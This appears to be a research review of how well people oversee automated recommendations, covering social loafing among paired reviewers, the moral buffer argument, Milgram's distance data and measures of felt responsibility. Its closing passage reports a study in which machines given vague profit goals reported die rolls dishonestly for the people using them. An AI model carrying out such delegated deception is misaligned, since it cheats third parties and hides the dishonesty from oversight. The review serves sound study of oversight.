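| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
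|---|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| A person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| At least one member of a pair | 125 | 87% |

People with a partner checked about a quarter less. They also checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they said they felt, so asking reviewers whether they take the job seriously may not reveal that they are checking less.

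As a team, the pairs checked 13 more diagnoses than individuals did, or about 11% more with twice the staff. The difference was not significant, but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit of that size.

These figures also help distinguish loafing from correlated errors. Each person with a partner left 41% of the diagnoses unchecked. If the partners' omissions had been unrelated, both would have skipped the same diagnosis about 17% of the time. They did so 13% of the time, so their omissions didn't overlap more than expected by chance. The pairs lost most of their advantage because each person checked less.

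Loafing would have cancelled the benefit if each partner had skipped 47% of the diagnoses, because both would then have skipped 22% of them (47% of 47%), the same share that people skipped when working alone. More careful reviewers would have to reduce their effort much more to lose the benefit. If someone working alone misses 5% of errors, two people whose errors are unrelated still do better until each misses more than 22%. A second reviewer who loafs may therefore add too little to justify the extra work, even if the pair does no worse than one person.

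The automation in that experiment never failed, so there were no errors to catch. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the job and expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the pairs' combined performance was no better than an individual's.

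Other participants also shared the job but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as much as people working alone and found a similar number of failures, so the pairs did better than individuals. This is the clearest evidence that a second reviewer can help. It also suggests that much of the loafing comes from people's belief that nobody will notice their own contribution, and an organisation can change that belief.

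Cummings instead proposes designing systems that need as few people as possible to make a decision. This would reduce loafing, but it would also remove the second person's chance to catch errors. Cymek's results support keeping both reviewers where each can be judged individually.

### Checking after someone else

In the experiments above, both partners worked at the same time, but approval usually passes from one person to the next. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes a 2022 quality control experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes and the second saw this, the second checked less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone.

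Even a lone reviewer might loaf when a machine does the first check. Cummings suggests that people can treat a computer as another member of the group and off-load responsibility to it.

*Lean back or lean in?* tested a similar idea with 42 students who looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked, and half worked without the marks. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

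The two groups spent about the same time on each picture and uncovered about as much of it. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. The researchers suspect that students working after the robot looked at the pictures without really taking in what they saw, as some participants in Manzey's life-support experiment seem to have done. A second reviewer who opens every file and spends the expected time on it could have the same problem.

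Practice might also explain the difference. By the final quarter, students working alone had searched for 72 unmarked defects, while those following the robot had seen only defects it had already marked. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The reported p-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would probably give a value just above the usual .05 threshold.

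### Can more reviewers make things worse?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) addressed this question for guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American facilities. Sagan warned that adding them could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

He identified three ways adding guards could backfire. An extra guard might cause a common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several protections together. For example, the guard might secretly help the attackers. Guards might shirk because they expect others to do the work. An organisation might overcompensate, taking greater risks because it feels safer.

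In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan's result on shirking depends heavily on the numbers he assumed. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn suggested that each new guard might instead reduce the others' effectiveness by 15% or just 5% of its current level. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

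| Number of guards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each loses 15 percentage points per extra guard | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Each loses 15% of current effectiveness per extra guard | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Each loses 5% of current effectiveness per extra guard | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, six guards would fail completely because each would have become useless. Bunn considers this implausible, since many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. But he points out that no public data show which curve is right.

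In all three versions a second guard helps, but they differ on whether a fourth or fifth does, which matters to an organisation that adds another approver after every failure. All three also assume that the guards' failures are otherwise unrelated, so shared weaknesses would reduce the benefit further. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's argument and found that common-mode errors and shirking caused problems but overcompensation did not. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how strong these effects are among real guards or reviewers.

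Extra people can also make each individual more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. Similarly, a reviewer who doubts the machine might find it easier to object with a colleague's support. A larger staff also allows organisations to require two people for critical tasks, as those that handle nuclear weapons routinely do.

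### An analyst, a lawyer and a commander

Suppose a machine nominates a target, and an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all approve the strike. The lawyer may be asking whether the strike would be lawful if the identification is correct, and the commander whether its benefits outweigh its harms. If both treat the identification as settled, only the analyst has checked it, even though three people approved the strike.

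If the analyst approves 54% of wrong identifications, as students did in the crew experiment, the chain also approves 54%. If all three made their own checks, with the same error rate and unrelated errors, the chain would approve only about 16%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for real military staff.

The lawyer and the commander may still catch other mistakes. A lawyer might stop a strike that would be unlawful even against a correctly identified target. But stopping such a strike is not a second check on the identification, and neither is a signature from someone who has seen only the machine's output and the analyst's approval of it.

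Adding independent reviewers also increases wrongful rejections, because each one can veto a correct identification. If three reviewers each approve 94% of correct identifications and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve only 83%. An organisation that sees no increase in rejections after adding a layer of approval should therefore ask whether the new reviewer is checking anything.

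Some military work does aim for a genuine second view. In *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, a thesis on Apache attack helicopters, Bakx (2010) argues that having two pilots provides "social redundancy" on battlefields where enemy troops may be hard to recognise. The pilots can question each other and may notice different things outside. This advantage is plausible, but the argument does not show how many mistaken identifications the second pilot prevents.

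Cymek's experiments with individual feedback remain the best evidence that a second review can work, although they tested people monitoring a simulated plant. Requiring separate decisions, as EU law does for some biometric identifications, makes it easier to see what each person contributed. But feedback on accuracy also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters already know this in a laboratory, while the people who approve a strike may never learn whether the identification was correct.

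## What is the moral buffer argument?

The moral buffer argument is that a computer interface can make people feel less responsible for the harm they do through it, and therefore deliberate less before doing it. Research on obedience supports parts of this argument, but Mary Cummings, who proposed it, reports no experiment on weapons interfaces in either of her main papers on it.

Cummings is concerned with reviewers whose approval can kill someone, whereas a wrong response in the experiments on automation bias harmed nobody. She argues that the interface can weaken these reviewers' reasons to hesitate.

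### The steps of the argument

The argument grew out of design work. Cummings (2003), in *Ethical and social issues in the design of weapon control computer interfaces*, used the development of one such interface to discuss its users' sense of moral responsibility. Her 2004 paper, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, concerns weapons that need a person only when their goal changes, and swarms that leave people even less to decide. She does not number the steps of her argument, but in the 2006 paper they are roughly these:

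1. An interface puts physical and emotional distance between users and the people they harm, and distance makes harming people easier.
2. Users treat the computer as an agent that makes decisions, and may come to see it as a legitimate authority.
3. Large systems divide up the work, so users may not understand what their own part of it leads to.
4. Users therefore feel less responsible for the result and less accountable for it.
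5. Because they feel less responsible, they deliberate less before killing.

Cummings words most of the argument cautiously, saying that an interface "may" become a moral buffer. It takes little evidence to show that something could happen, but a designer considering a slower or less convenient interface also needs to know how often it happens and how large the effect is.

She expects the effect to be greatest among educated officers who can approve or refuse a launch. These officers have the most authority, so they can't attribute the decision to a superior as a junior operator can, but they can attribute it to the computer.

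### Missiles, a cartoon dog and a hospital prognosis

Cummings gives the example of missiles that operators can redirect to a new target in flight within minutes. Older weapons required months of planning and could not change course after launch. She fears that commanders who can choose a new target with a mouse click, from over 1,000 miles away, will do so without the careful thought that the older weapons required.

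This example involves time pressure as well as distance. Commanders who have minutes instead of months will deliberate less, however responsible they feel. Distance may not have changed much, because a long-range missile on a fixed course also hits people its operators never see. Redirecting a missile can even prevent harm, since an officer who learns that civilians have arrived can send it elsewhere.

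Another example is an Excel-based military program for planning missile strikes, in which a happy cartoon dog represented the help feature. The likely user was a mid-career officer with authority to choose targets and weapons. Cummings argues that such a cheerful picture could make planning people's deaths feel more like a game. She considers the objection that a friendly interface relieves stress, but replies that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to relieve it.

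The dog may not have been a deliberate choice, because Microsoft Office came with animated helpers at the time, including a dog. Cummings presents no evidence that the dog affected anyone's decisions. An experimenter could test this quite easily by giving officers the same planning tool with and without the dog.

Cummings's medical example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a system that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommend using it only for consultation, but she describes how it could come to replace a doctor's decision. If it keeps making accurate recommendations, overworked staff may rely on it more and more until its output becomes the default. A doctor could then feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

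According to Cummings, people generally regard APACHE as good at predicting outcomes for groups, not individuals. Suppose it correctly estimates that 95% of patients with certain symptoms will die even with treatment. If doctors withdraw life support from 100 such patients, about five who would have survived will die. All 100 deaths will then appear to confirm the prognosis, and staff may trust the system even more. The example is hypothetical, and Cummings does not report a hospital where this happened.

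### How a moral buffer differs from moral disengagement

In Bandura's theory, people disengage morally in ways such as using euphemisms, dehumanising their victims or shifting responsibility to someone else. A moral buffer can make this easier, but people can disengage without one. For example, a soldier in hand-to-hand combat may think of the enemy as less than human. A person using a remote weapon can also still feel fully responsible for its effects.

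Another difference is that a moral buffer may affect people who do not want to excuse themselves. Cummings suggests that users may assign moral agency to a computer without realising it. The distinction is useful in practice because designers can change an interface much more easily than they can change its users' consciences.

However, she does not apply the distinction consistently. She describes the military term "distant punishment" as a form of moral buffering, although it is a euphemism and so belongs among Bandura's mechanisms. She also uses "moral buffer" for both the interface and the distancing it produces, so readers can easily assume that any remote weapons interface is a moral buffer. To find out whether a particular interface is one, researchers would have to measure how responsible people feel with and without it.

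### Milgram's evidence on distance

Cummings's main experimental evidence about distance comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to an actor playing a "learner" who made mistakes on a memory test. Cummings reports that 70% of participants refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35% when the learner was in a remote place.

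In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results against Milgram's handwritten records. Their counts show that the 70% figure comes from a more extreme condition than the one Cummings describes.

| Where the learner was | Participants who continued to the maximum shock | Share who refused |
|---|---|---|
| In another room, without crying out | 26 of 40 | 35% |
| In another room, crying out | 25 of 40 | 37.5% |
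| In the same room | 16 of 40 | 60% |
| In the same room, with the participant holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 70% |

When the learner was simply in the same room, 60% refused, so the difference from the remote condition is 25 percentage points instead of 35. With only 40 people in each condition, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 46 points.

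The direction of the effect is better established. Haslam and colleagues combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that people were less likely to continue when the learner was closer, even after allowing for other differences. *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports a similar effect in a newer study. According to Medical Xpress (2024), that study had 160 participants and its shocks stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, while Milgram's went up to 450 volts.

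In Milgram's obedience experiments, hearing the learner cry out from another room made almost no difference to whether participants obeyed. Knowing about someone's suffering may therefore have less effect than being near them. If so, adding casualty estimates to a weapons interface might do little to restore the reluctance to harm someone that people feel in a victim's presence.

Distance also had very little effect on people who were not under orders. In one condition, participants chose the shock level themselves, and only one of the 40 went to the maximum, although the learner was again in another room. The officers Cummings is concerned about can also refuse, so Milgram's results are a good guide to their behaviour only if a machine's recommendation affects them much as an order would.

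Milgram extended his findings to war. He suggested that a bombardier knows his weapons will cause suffering and death but has no emotional response to this. He did not study bombardiers, so this was an interpretation. Haslam and colleagues also note that many participants in his experiments seem to have doubted that the set-up was real, and that the experimenter often departed from the published script.

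### The dispute over resistance to killing

Cummings also relies on Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, who argues that most people strongly resist killing but that this resistance weakens with distance. He says it is strongest in hand-to-hand combat and weakest among bomber and artillery crews, who almost never refuse to fire. He adds that screens and thermal sights create emotional distance by making the target seem less human.

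Much of Grossman's evidence comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who claimed that only about 15–20% of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey accepts that Marshall's methods have drawn sharp criticism and that his percentages may be wrong, but considers the general finding sound. He cites Grossman's example of the Battle of Gettysburg, where 90% of the 27,574 muskets recovered from the battlefield were still loaded, including one that had been loaded 23 times without being fired.

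But Sharkey also points out that soldiers fear being killed, and that distance reduces this fear as well as any reluctance to kill. A bomber crew's willingness to fire therefore doesn't show whether their fear or their reluctance has weakened. The Gettysburg musket is also ambiguous evidence, because a terrified soldier might have kept reloading it without noticing that it hadn't fired.

In *Killing for their Country*, Engen (2012) finds little support in biology, psychology or military history for an innate resistance to killing. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no sign of the statistics he would have needed, and his assistants could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Engen also argues that Milgram's results count against Grossman, because 30% of participants continued to the maximum shock even while holding the learner's hand to the plate.

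Canadian records suggest the same. History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys* reports that Engen found the vast majority of Canadian infantrymen took part in firefights and returned enemy fire. Engen (2011) concludes more cautiously in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that it is premature to apply Marshall's findings beyond the soldiers he studied.

These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that nearly everyone has an innate resistance to killing. Cummings's argument requires only that people find it easier to harm someone at a distance. Despite their limitations, Milgram's experiments are better evidence for that than Grossman's history.

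### Do users see the computer as an agent or an authority?

Cummings cites a 1997 study by Friedman and Millett to support the claim that users treat computers as agents. They interviewed 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. This is interesting because the students had technical training, but the sample was small and unrepresentative, and the students were giving opinions, not making dangerous decisions. A person can also blame a computer for part of an error and still accept full responsibility for approving its recommendation.

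Cummings also cites research on airline pilots, who ask questions such as "What is it doing?" about their flight automation. These questions show that pilots find the system hard to follow, but not that they hold it morally responsible, since people ask the same thing about ordinary appliances such as washing machines.

She offers no direct evidence that users see decision aids as legitimate authorities. Milgram's results suggest that legitimacy may matter less than she assumes. In one condition, another apparent participant took over from the scientist and chose the shock levels, and 11 of 20 people still continued to the maximum. Explicit instructions had a much stronger effect. No machine gave the instructions in these experiments, but if the pattern carries over, people might comply with a recommendation worded as a command even if they do not regard the computer as an authority.

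Cummings relies on a theoretical chapter by Friedman and Kahn for the claim that divided work hides the result, but another of Milgram's conditions supports it better. When participants only read out the test questions and someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end, compared with 25 of 40 who gave the shocks themselves. An analyst who checks a target for someone else to attack may feel similarly detached. The comparison isn't exact, because Milgram's participants were assisting, whereas a reviewer's approval allows the action to go ahead.

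*Crimes of Dispassion* compares autonomous weapons to historical episodes such as colonial warfare and genocide, in which diffused responsibility also made killing systematic. But these episodes had many causes, so they cannot show how much the division of work contributed.

The final steps of the argument have the least support. Cummings quotes warnings from the engineer Thomas Sheridan to show that people may feel less responsible when they use automation, but these warnings are not measurements. Her best evidence that responsibility affects how careful people are is the 2000 experiment in which students who were held accountable made fewer errors, but that experiment did not vary how responsible the students felt for harming anyone. Later researchers have measured felt responsibility directly, though usually in tasks very different from war.

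### Distance from the victim and deference to the machine

Cummings's term "moral buffer" combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that distance from the victim makes killing easier. The second is that people defer to a machine's recommendation and feel that the machine made the decision.

| | Chooses the action without a machine's recommendation | Approves a machine's recommendation |
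|---|---|---|
| Close to the person affected | A soldier who fires at an enemy nearby | A doctor at the bedside who follows APACHE's prognosis |
| Far from the person affected | A drone pilot who identifies a target on live video | An officer who approves a target that a machine has nominated |

Distance from the person affected and deference to a machine can occur separately. A drone pilot may be thousands of miles from the target but have watched the person for hours and identified them without a machine's advice. A doctor using APACHE may know the patient and still defer to the prognosis, so APACHE is an example of deference rather than distance. In Milgram's experiment, the learner was in another room, but no machine gave advice.

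*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* makes a related point about "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners want to apply to such weapons. The person who launches a weapon today is often thousands of miles away but still decides to launch it, so physical distance alone does not determine how much control someone has.

The two problems also need different remedies. Live video of the people in a target area might make an officer more aware of what a strike will do to them. But it won't reveal that the machine has confused one man with another if the officer has no independent way to identify him. Better evidence of the man's identity might let the officer correct the machine's error, but leave the officer just as detached from the man's death.

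An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly varying whether participants see the person affected and whether they receive a machine's recommendation. If detachment appeared only among people who received a recommendation, distance would not explain it. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table would not separate the effects, because those cells differ in both factors.

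### The cubicle warrior

Cummings argues that operators may feel less responsible. Royakkers and van Est (2010) go further and argue that a "cubicle warrior", someone who controls an armed robot from behind a screen, cannot reasonably be held responsible for their decisions.

They start from the principle that people are responsible only for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. Screens that resemble video games dehumanise the enemy, they argue, so operators become morally disengaged and are no longer fully aware of what their decisions do to people. They expect three developments to make this worse:

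- Designers may replace realistic images with abstract ones to protect operators from stress.
- Robots may give ethical advice or refuse orders, so that operators stop making moral judgements themselves. Here they cite Cummings's moral buffer.
- Faster operations may leave operators to act on a simplified picture that they have no time to check.

Their evidence for present-day detachment is thin. It includes remarks by people who compared killing to a video game or to squashing an ant. They attribute the ant remark to a cubicle warrior, but it appears to come from Steven Green, an American infantryman interviewed in Iraq in 2006. If so, the remark shows that a soldier can be indifferent to killing without a screen or much distance.

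They also report that drone crews suffer stress, partly because they can fire missiles at people and be home for dinner the same evening. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On Killing Remotely* discusses a book by Phelps that extends the idea of moral injury, a lasting distress about one's part in harming others, to people who kill remotely without being in danger. Operators with this distress evidently still have some sense of what they did. But the distress may come only afterwards, so it doesn't show that they deliberated carefully beforehand.

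A more basic objection concerns the requirement to act knowingly, which Royakkers and van Est say includes what people can reasonably be expected to know. A drone operator can be expected to know that a missile kills real people, even if the image on the screen feels like a game. If emotional detachment removed responsibility, an infantryman who had learned to despise the enemy could use the same excuse.

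Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, also argues that people can keep both control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. An officer who asks a machine to find vehicles matching a description, then examines the results, is using it to carry out a search the officer has chosen. But an officer who approves whatever appears on a list has left much of the judgement to the machine.

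Royakkers and van Est are more convincing about operators who cannot check what they see. Such an operator may know that the strike will kill someone, and feel responsible for it, but be unable to discover that the machine has chosen the wrong person. Much of the responsibility then lies with whoever designed the system or decided to use it that way.

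## Do machine recommendations weaken people's sense of responsibility?

People feel less responsible for an outcome when a machine leaves them nothing meaningful to decide. It is less clear whether a recommendation has the same effect on people who can still reject it. A weak sense of responsibility can also be accurate, because some reviewers contribute very little to the outcome.

### Only one option left

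Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flight videos. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared on the screen. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system had greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group.

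For the first nine flights, the AI was perfectly accurate and always left the correct action available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with one available action felt significantly less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Faas and colleagues do not report an effect size, but their test statistic (H = 98.87) implies that the number of options explained about 36% of the variation in the ranks of the ratings. That is large compared with the effect of about 6% that they designed the experiment to detect.

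This supports the step in Cummings's argument where users feel less responsible, but the cause seems to have been the lack of a choice. People left with two options after the AI ruled out four of the six actions felt about as responsible as people who could choose freely. If a machine's involvement alone weakened responsibility, their ratings should have been lower too. The experiment had no group whose options were restricted by a person, so it can't show whether it mattered that a machine restricted them.

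Having one available action resembles approving or rejecting a recommendation, but rejecting it could not save the drone. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. A pilot who rejects a wrong instruction to shut down an engine prevents the harm, so the pilot has a meaningful choice even with only one recommendation, and may feel more like the participants who had two options.

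Earlier crashes could also explain part of the difference. People with one available action made better decisions on the first nine flights, so they crashed the drone less often. The others may have had their earlier crashes in mind when they answered.

If participants were thinking only of the final crash, the low ratings were arguably more accurate, because nobody in any group could have prevented it. The people with several options felt more responsible for the crash because they had made a choice, although none of their choices would have helped.

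Faas and colleagues also suggest that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because they held it as responsible as its developer. The wording of the question makes this uncertain, since people might say a storm was responsible for a crash without thinking the storm had done anything wrong.

### Measuring how much a person contributes

To judge whether a reviewer's sense of responsibility is accurate, researchers need a separate measure of what the reviewer contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed one based on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. If X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's classification, then:

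responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will decide, measured in bits. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has one bit of uncertainty. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's classification is known. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty that the classification does not resolve, and Douer and Meyer attribute that share to the person.

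Suppose a machine classes half of a factory's products as defective, and an inspector agrees with 90% of its classifications of each kind. The inspector rejects half of all products, so H(X) is one bit. Once the machine's classification is known, the remaining uncertainty is:

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits

The inspector's share of responsibility is therefore 47%. The same calculation for other rates of agreement gives:

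| How often the inspector agrees with the machine | Inspector's share |
|---|---|
| 50%, no more than by chance | 100% |
| 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has some independent information. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. In their model, it makes no difference whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it, though the model ignores time pressure.

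The operator's share also depends on whether the operator and the machine's designers agree on how much each kind of mistake matters. In one example with a far superior machine, the share was below 10% when their priorities matched. It rose to 40–50% when their priorities were very different, because the operator had good reason to disagree with the machine more often. A reviewer who worries much more about civilian deaths than the designers did could therefore contribute a good deal, even if the machine is better at recognising targets.

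However, the measure captures influence, not the quality of a review. An inspector who ignored the machine and decided by coin toss would score 100%. An inspector who checked every product carefully and found the machine right each time would score 0%, the same as one who accepted every recommendation without checking.

The result can also depend heavily on which cases are included. Suppose a machine scans 1,000 vehicles and nominates 50 as targets, and a reviewer approves 47 of them. The reviewer's share is about 6% across all 1,000 vehicles and 100% across the 50 nominations. Both figures are correct. The machine largely determined which vehicles to attack, but its output was the same for all 50 nominations, so it can't explain why the reviewer rejected three.

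### How well people judge their own contribution

People seem to judge their contribution fairly well. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) asked 60 students to imagine they were inspecting factory products and to classify rectangles as "intact" or "defective" by length. The two kinds overlapped in length, and the researchers varied the overlap to make the task easier or harder. Every student worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one.

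| Student's own ability | System | Optimal share | Actual share | Student's rating of their contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

The ratings followed the same order as the students' actual shares. The ratings came from three questions about how much the students had relied on the system, so they measure how much the students thought they had contributed rather than how much blame they would accept.

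Low-ability students who had the accurate system contributed almost four times the optimal share. They would have done better by following the system every time. Getting people more involved therefore does not always help, because they may replace the machine's good judgements with their own poor ones.

The students also rated whether a person using the system "remains responsible" for the classifications. Low-ability students gave an average of 4.3 for the accurate system, although they had rated their own contribution to its decisions at only 2.5. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the answers suggest that people can hold someone responsible even when they think that person contributes little.

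Douer and Meyer later tested whether observers see the user's contribution differently than the user does (*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, 2020). Thirty students did the same task with low ability while thirty others watched.

| Average rating of the user's contribution (1–7) | Less accurate system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4.5 | 2.5 |
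| Observers | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Douer and Meyer conclude that users of a far superior system may correctly feel that they contribute little, while observers such as managers may give them too much of the credit or blame. The claim about users is plausible for people who use such a system well, but the users in this experiment had an actual share of 49% with the accurate system, compared with an optimal 12%. If the seven-point scale is converted directly into percentages, 49% corresponds to a rating of 3.9, which would make the observers more accurate than the users. That conversion is crude because participants may not have used the scale this way. The experiment shows more clearly that observers saw less difference than users did between working with a good system and a poor one.

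Other research gives better support for the claim about observers. Douer and Meyer report that managers of a factory control room held its operators more responsible for failures than was justified. The underlying study, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), describes itself as a proof of concept. The public may misjudge drivers in a similar way. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid.

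### When a weak sense of responsibility is accurate

These findings complicate the moral buffer argument. A reviewer may feel little responsibility because the interface distorted their judgement, or because they correctly understood their position.

Suppose two reviewers approve every recommendation. One has ten seconds per case and sees only the machine's output, while the other has an hour and a reliable second source but never opens it. Both contribute nothing by Douer and Meyer's measure, and both would be right to say that the machine is making the decisions. But the second reviewer contributes nothing because they didn't check, and they are responsible for that failure.

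For the first reviewer, a stronger sense of responsibility would be misleading. Douer and Meyer warn that wrongly treating people as responsible can expose them to unfair legal liability and self-blame. Similarly, Longo (2026) argues in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that people who operate drone swarms may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree with the system.

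Averages can also mislead reviewers about individual cases. Someone who overrules the machine once in a hundred cases contributes little on average, but in that one case they may be the only person who can prevent a death.

An interface acts as a moral buffer in the harmful sense if people feel less responsible than they should, given what they could have found out and changed. A low responsibility rating on a questionnaire is not enough to show this, because researchers also need to know what information and options the person had.

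### Measuring the sense of agency

Sense of agency is the feeling that one is causing an action and its effects. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* links it to feelings of responsibility and regret. It is not the same as felt responsibility, though. A driver who skids on ice may feel little control over the car but still feel responsible for driving too fast.

Some researchers measure people's sense of responsibility through their perception of time. When people deliberately press a button and something happens shortly afterwards, they tend to perceive the delay as shorter than if the same movement had been involuntary. Psychologists call this intentional binding. Because people don't have to say how responsible they feel, they have less opportunity to give the answer they think the researcher wants.

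Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who were not experts in flying. The participants supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its heading when another aircraft blocked its path. The system always detected the conflict, and the researchers varied which of the remaining steps it also carried out.

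| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Sets it on the controls | Presses the button to start the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| 2 | System | Participant | Participant |
| 3 | System | System | Participant |
| 4 | System | System | System |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between the button press and a message showing whether the conflict was over. At the highest level, they estimated it from a light and a sound instead. The actual delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. After every nine manoeuvres, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused those manoeuvres.

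Both measures indicated a weaker sense of agency at each higher level of automation. The third level is the most relevant to approval, because the person only gives the final go-ahead. Participants at that level pressed the same button as at the first level, but perceived a longer delay and felt less that they had caused the manoeuvre. However, this may again be an accurate judgement. Berberian and colleagues observe that the explicit ratings matched how much people actually did, which was less at the higher levels.

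*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, concludes from the timing result that automation also weakens people's perception of the link between an action and its effect. That conclusion calls for caution because the level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, although earlier studies had generally found stronger binding at shorter delays. Participants also had less to do at the higher levels of automation, and waiting can feel longer when there is little else to think about.

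Critics make the more basic objection that the effect may not depend on deliberate action. Suzuki, Lush, Seth and Roseboom (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, found that people in virtual reality perceived a similarly shortened delay when they only watched a virtual hand press the button. The measure may therefore reflect how strongly people connect a cause with its effect, whether or not they were the cause. In that case, a longer perceived delay would be weak evidence that someone feels less like the author of an action, and even weaker evidence that they feel less responsible.

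### Orders and recommendations

Researchers have also used the timing measure to study obedience. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen, Cleeremans and Haggard gave participants the chance to earn a little money by taking it from another participant or by giving that person a painful electric shock. Sometimes the participants chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter told them what to do. Participants perceived a longer delay between pressing the key and hearing a tone when they were following orders.

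The experiment suggests that orders can weaken the sense of agency even when the victim is sitting nearby. But it has the same problem of interpretation as other timing studies. It also involved orders from a person, whereas a reviewer can normally reject a machine's recommendation.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue (2025) tested recommendations in a task closer to the one that concerns Cummings. Military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. They worked without an AI, with one that favoured attacking, or with one that was more cautious. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one.

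This is better evidence for a moral buffer than the delivery drone experiment, because the cadets could reject the advice and the stakes were lethal, though only imagined. The lower ratings may also have been partly accurate, since advice that changes people's decisions does reduce their own contribution.

In another experiment, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a version of the dictator game, in which one side decides how to divide money and the other has no say. Participants made the decision jointly with either another person or a machine, and the type of partner had no significant effect on how responsible or guilty they felt. This result doesn't support the idea that sharing a decision with a machine weakens people's sense of responsibility more than sharing it with a person, though people may feel less responsible whenever they share a decision.

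### Delegating dishonesty to a machine

Machines may also make it easier for people to do something they know is wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report the result of a die roll and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves. When they instead gave a machine a general goal, somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, only 12–16% were honest.

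People were much more honest when they had to give the machine explicit rules for what to report than when they could give it a general goal. A general goal let them profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it directly, which probably made it easier to think of themselves as honest. When people gave instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, so the effect may be due more to delegation than to AI.

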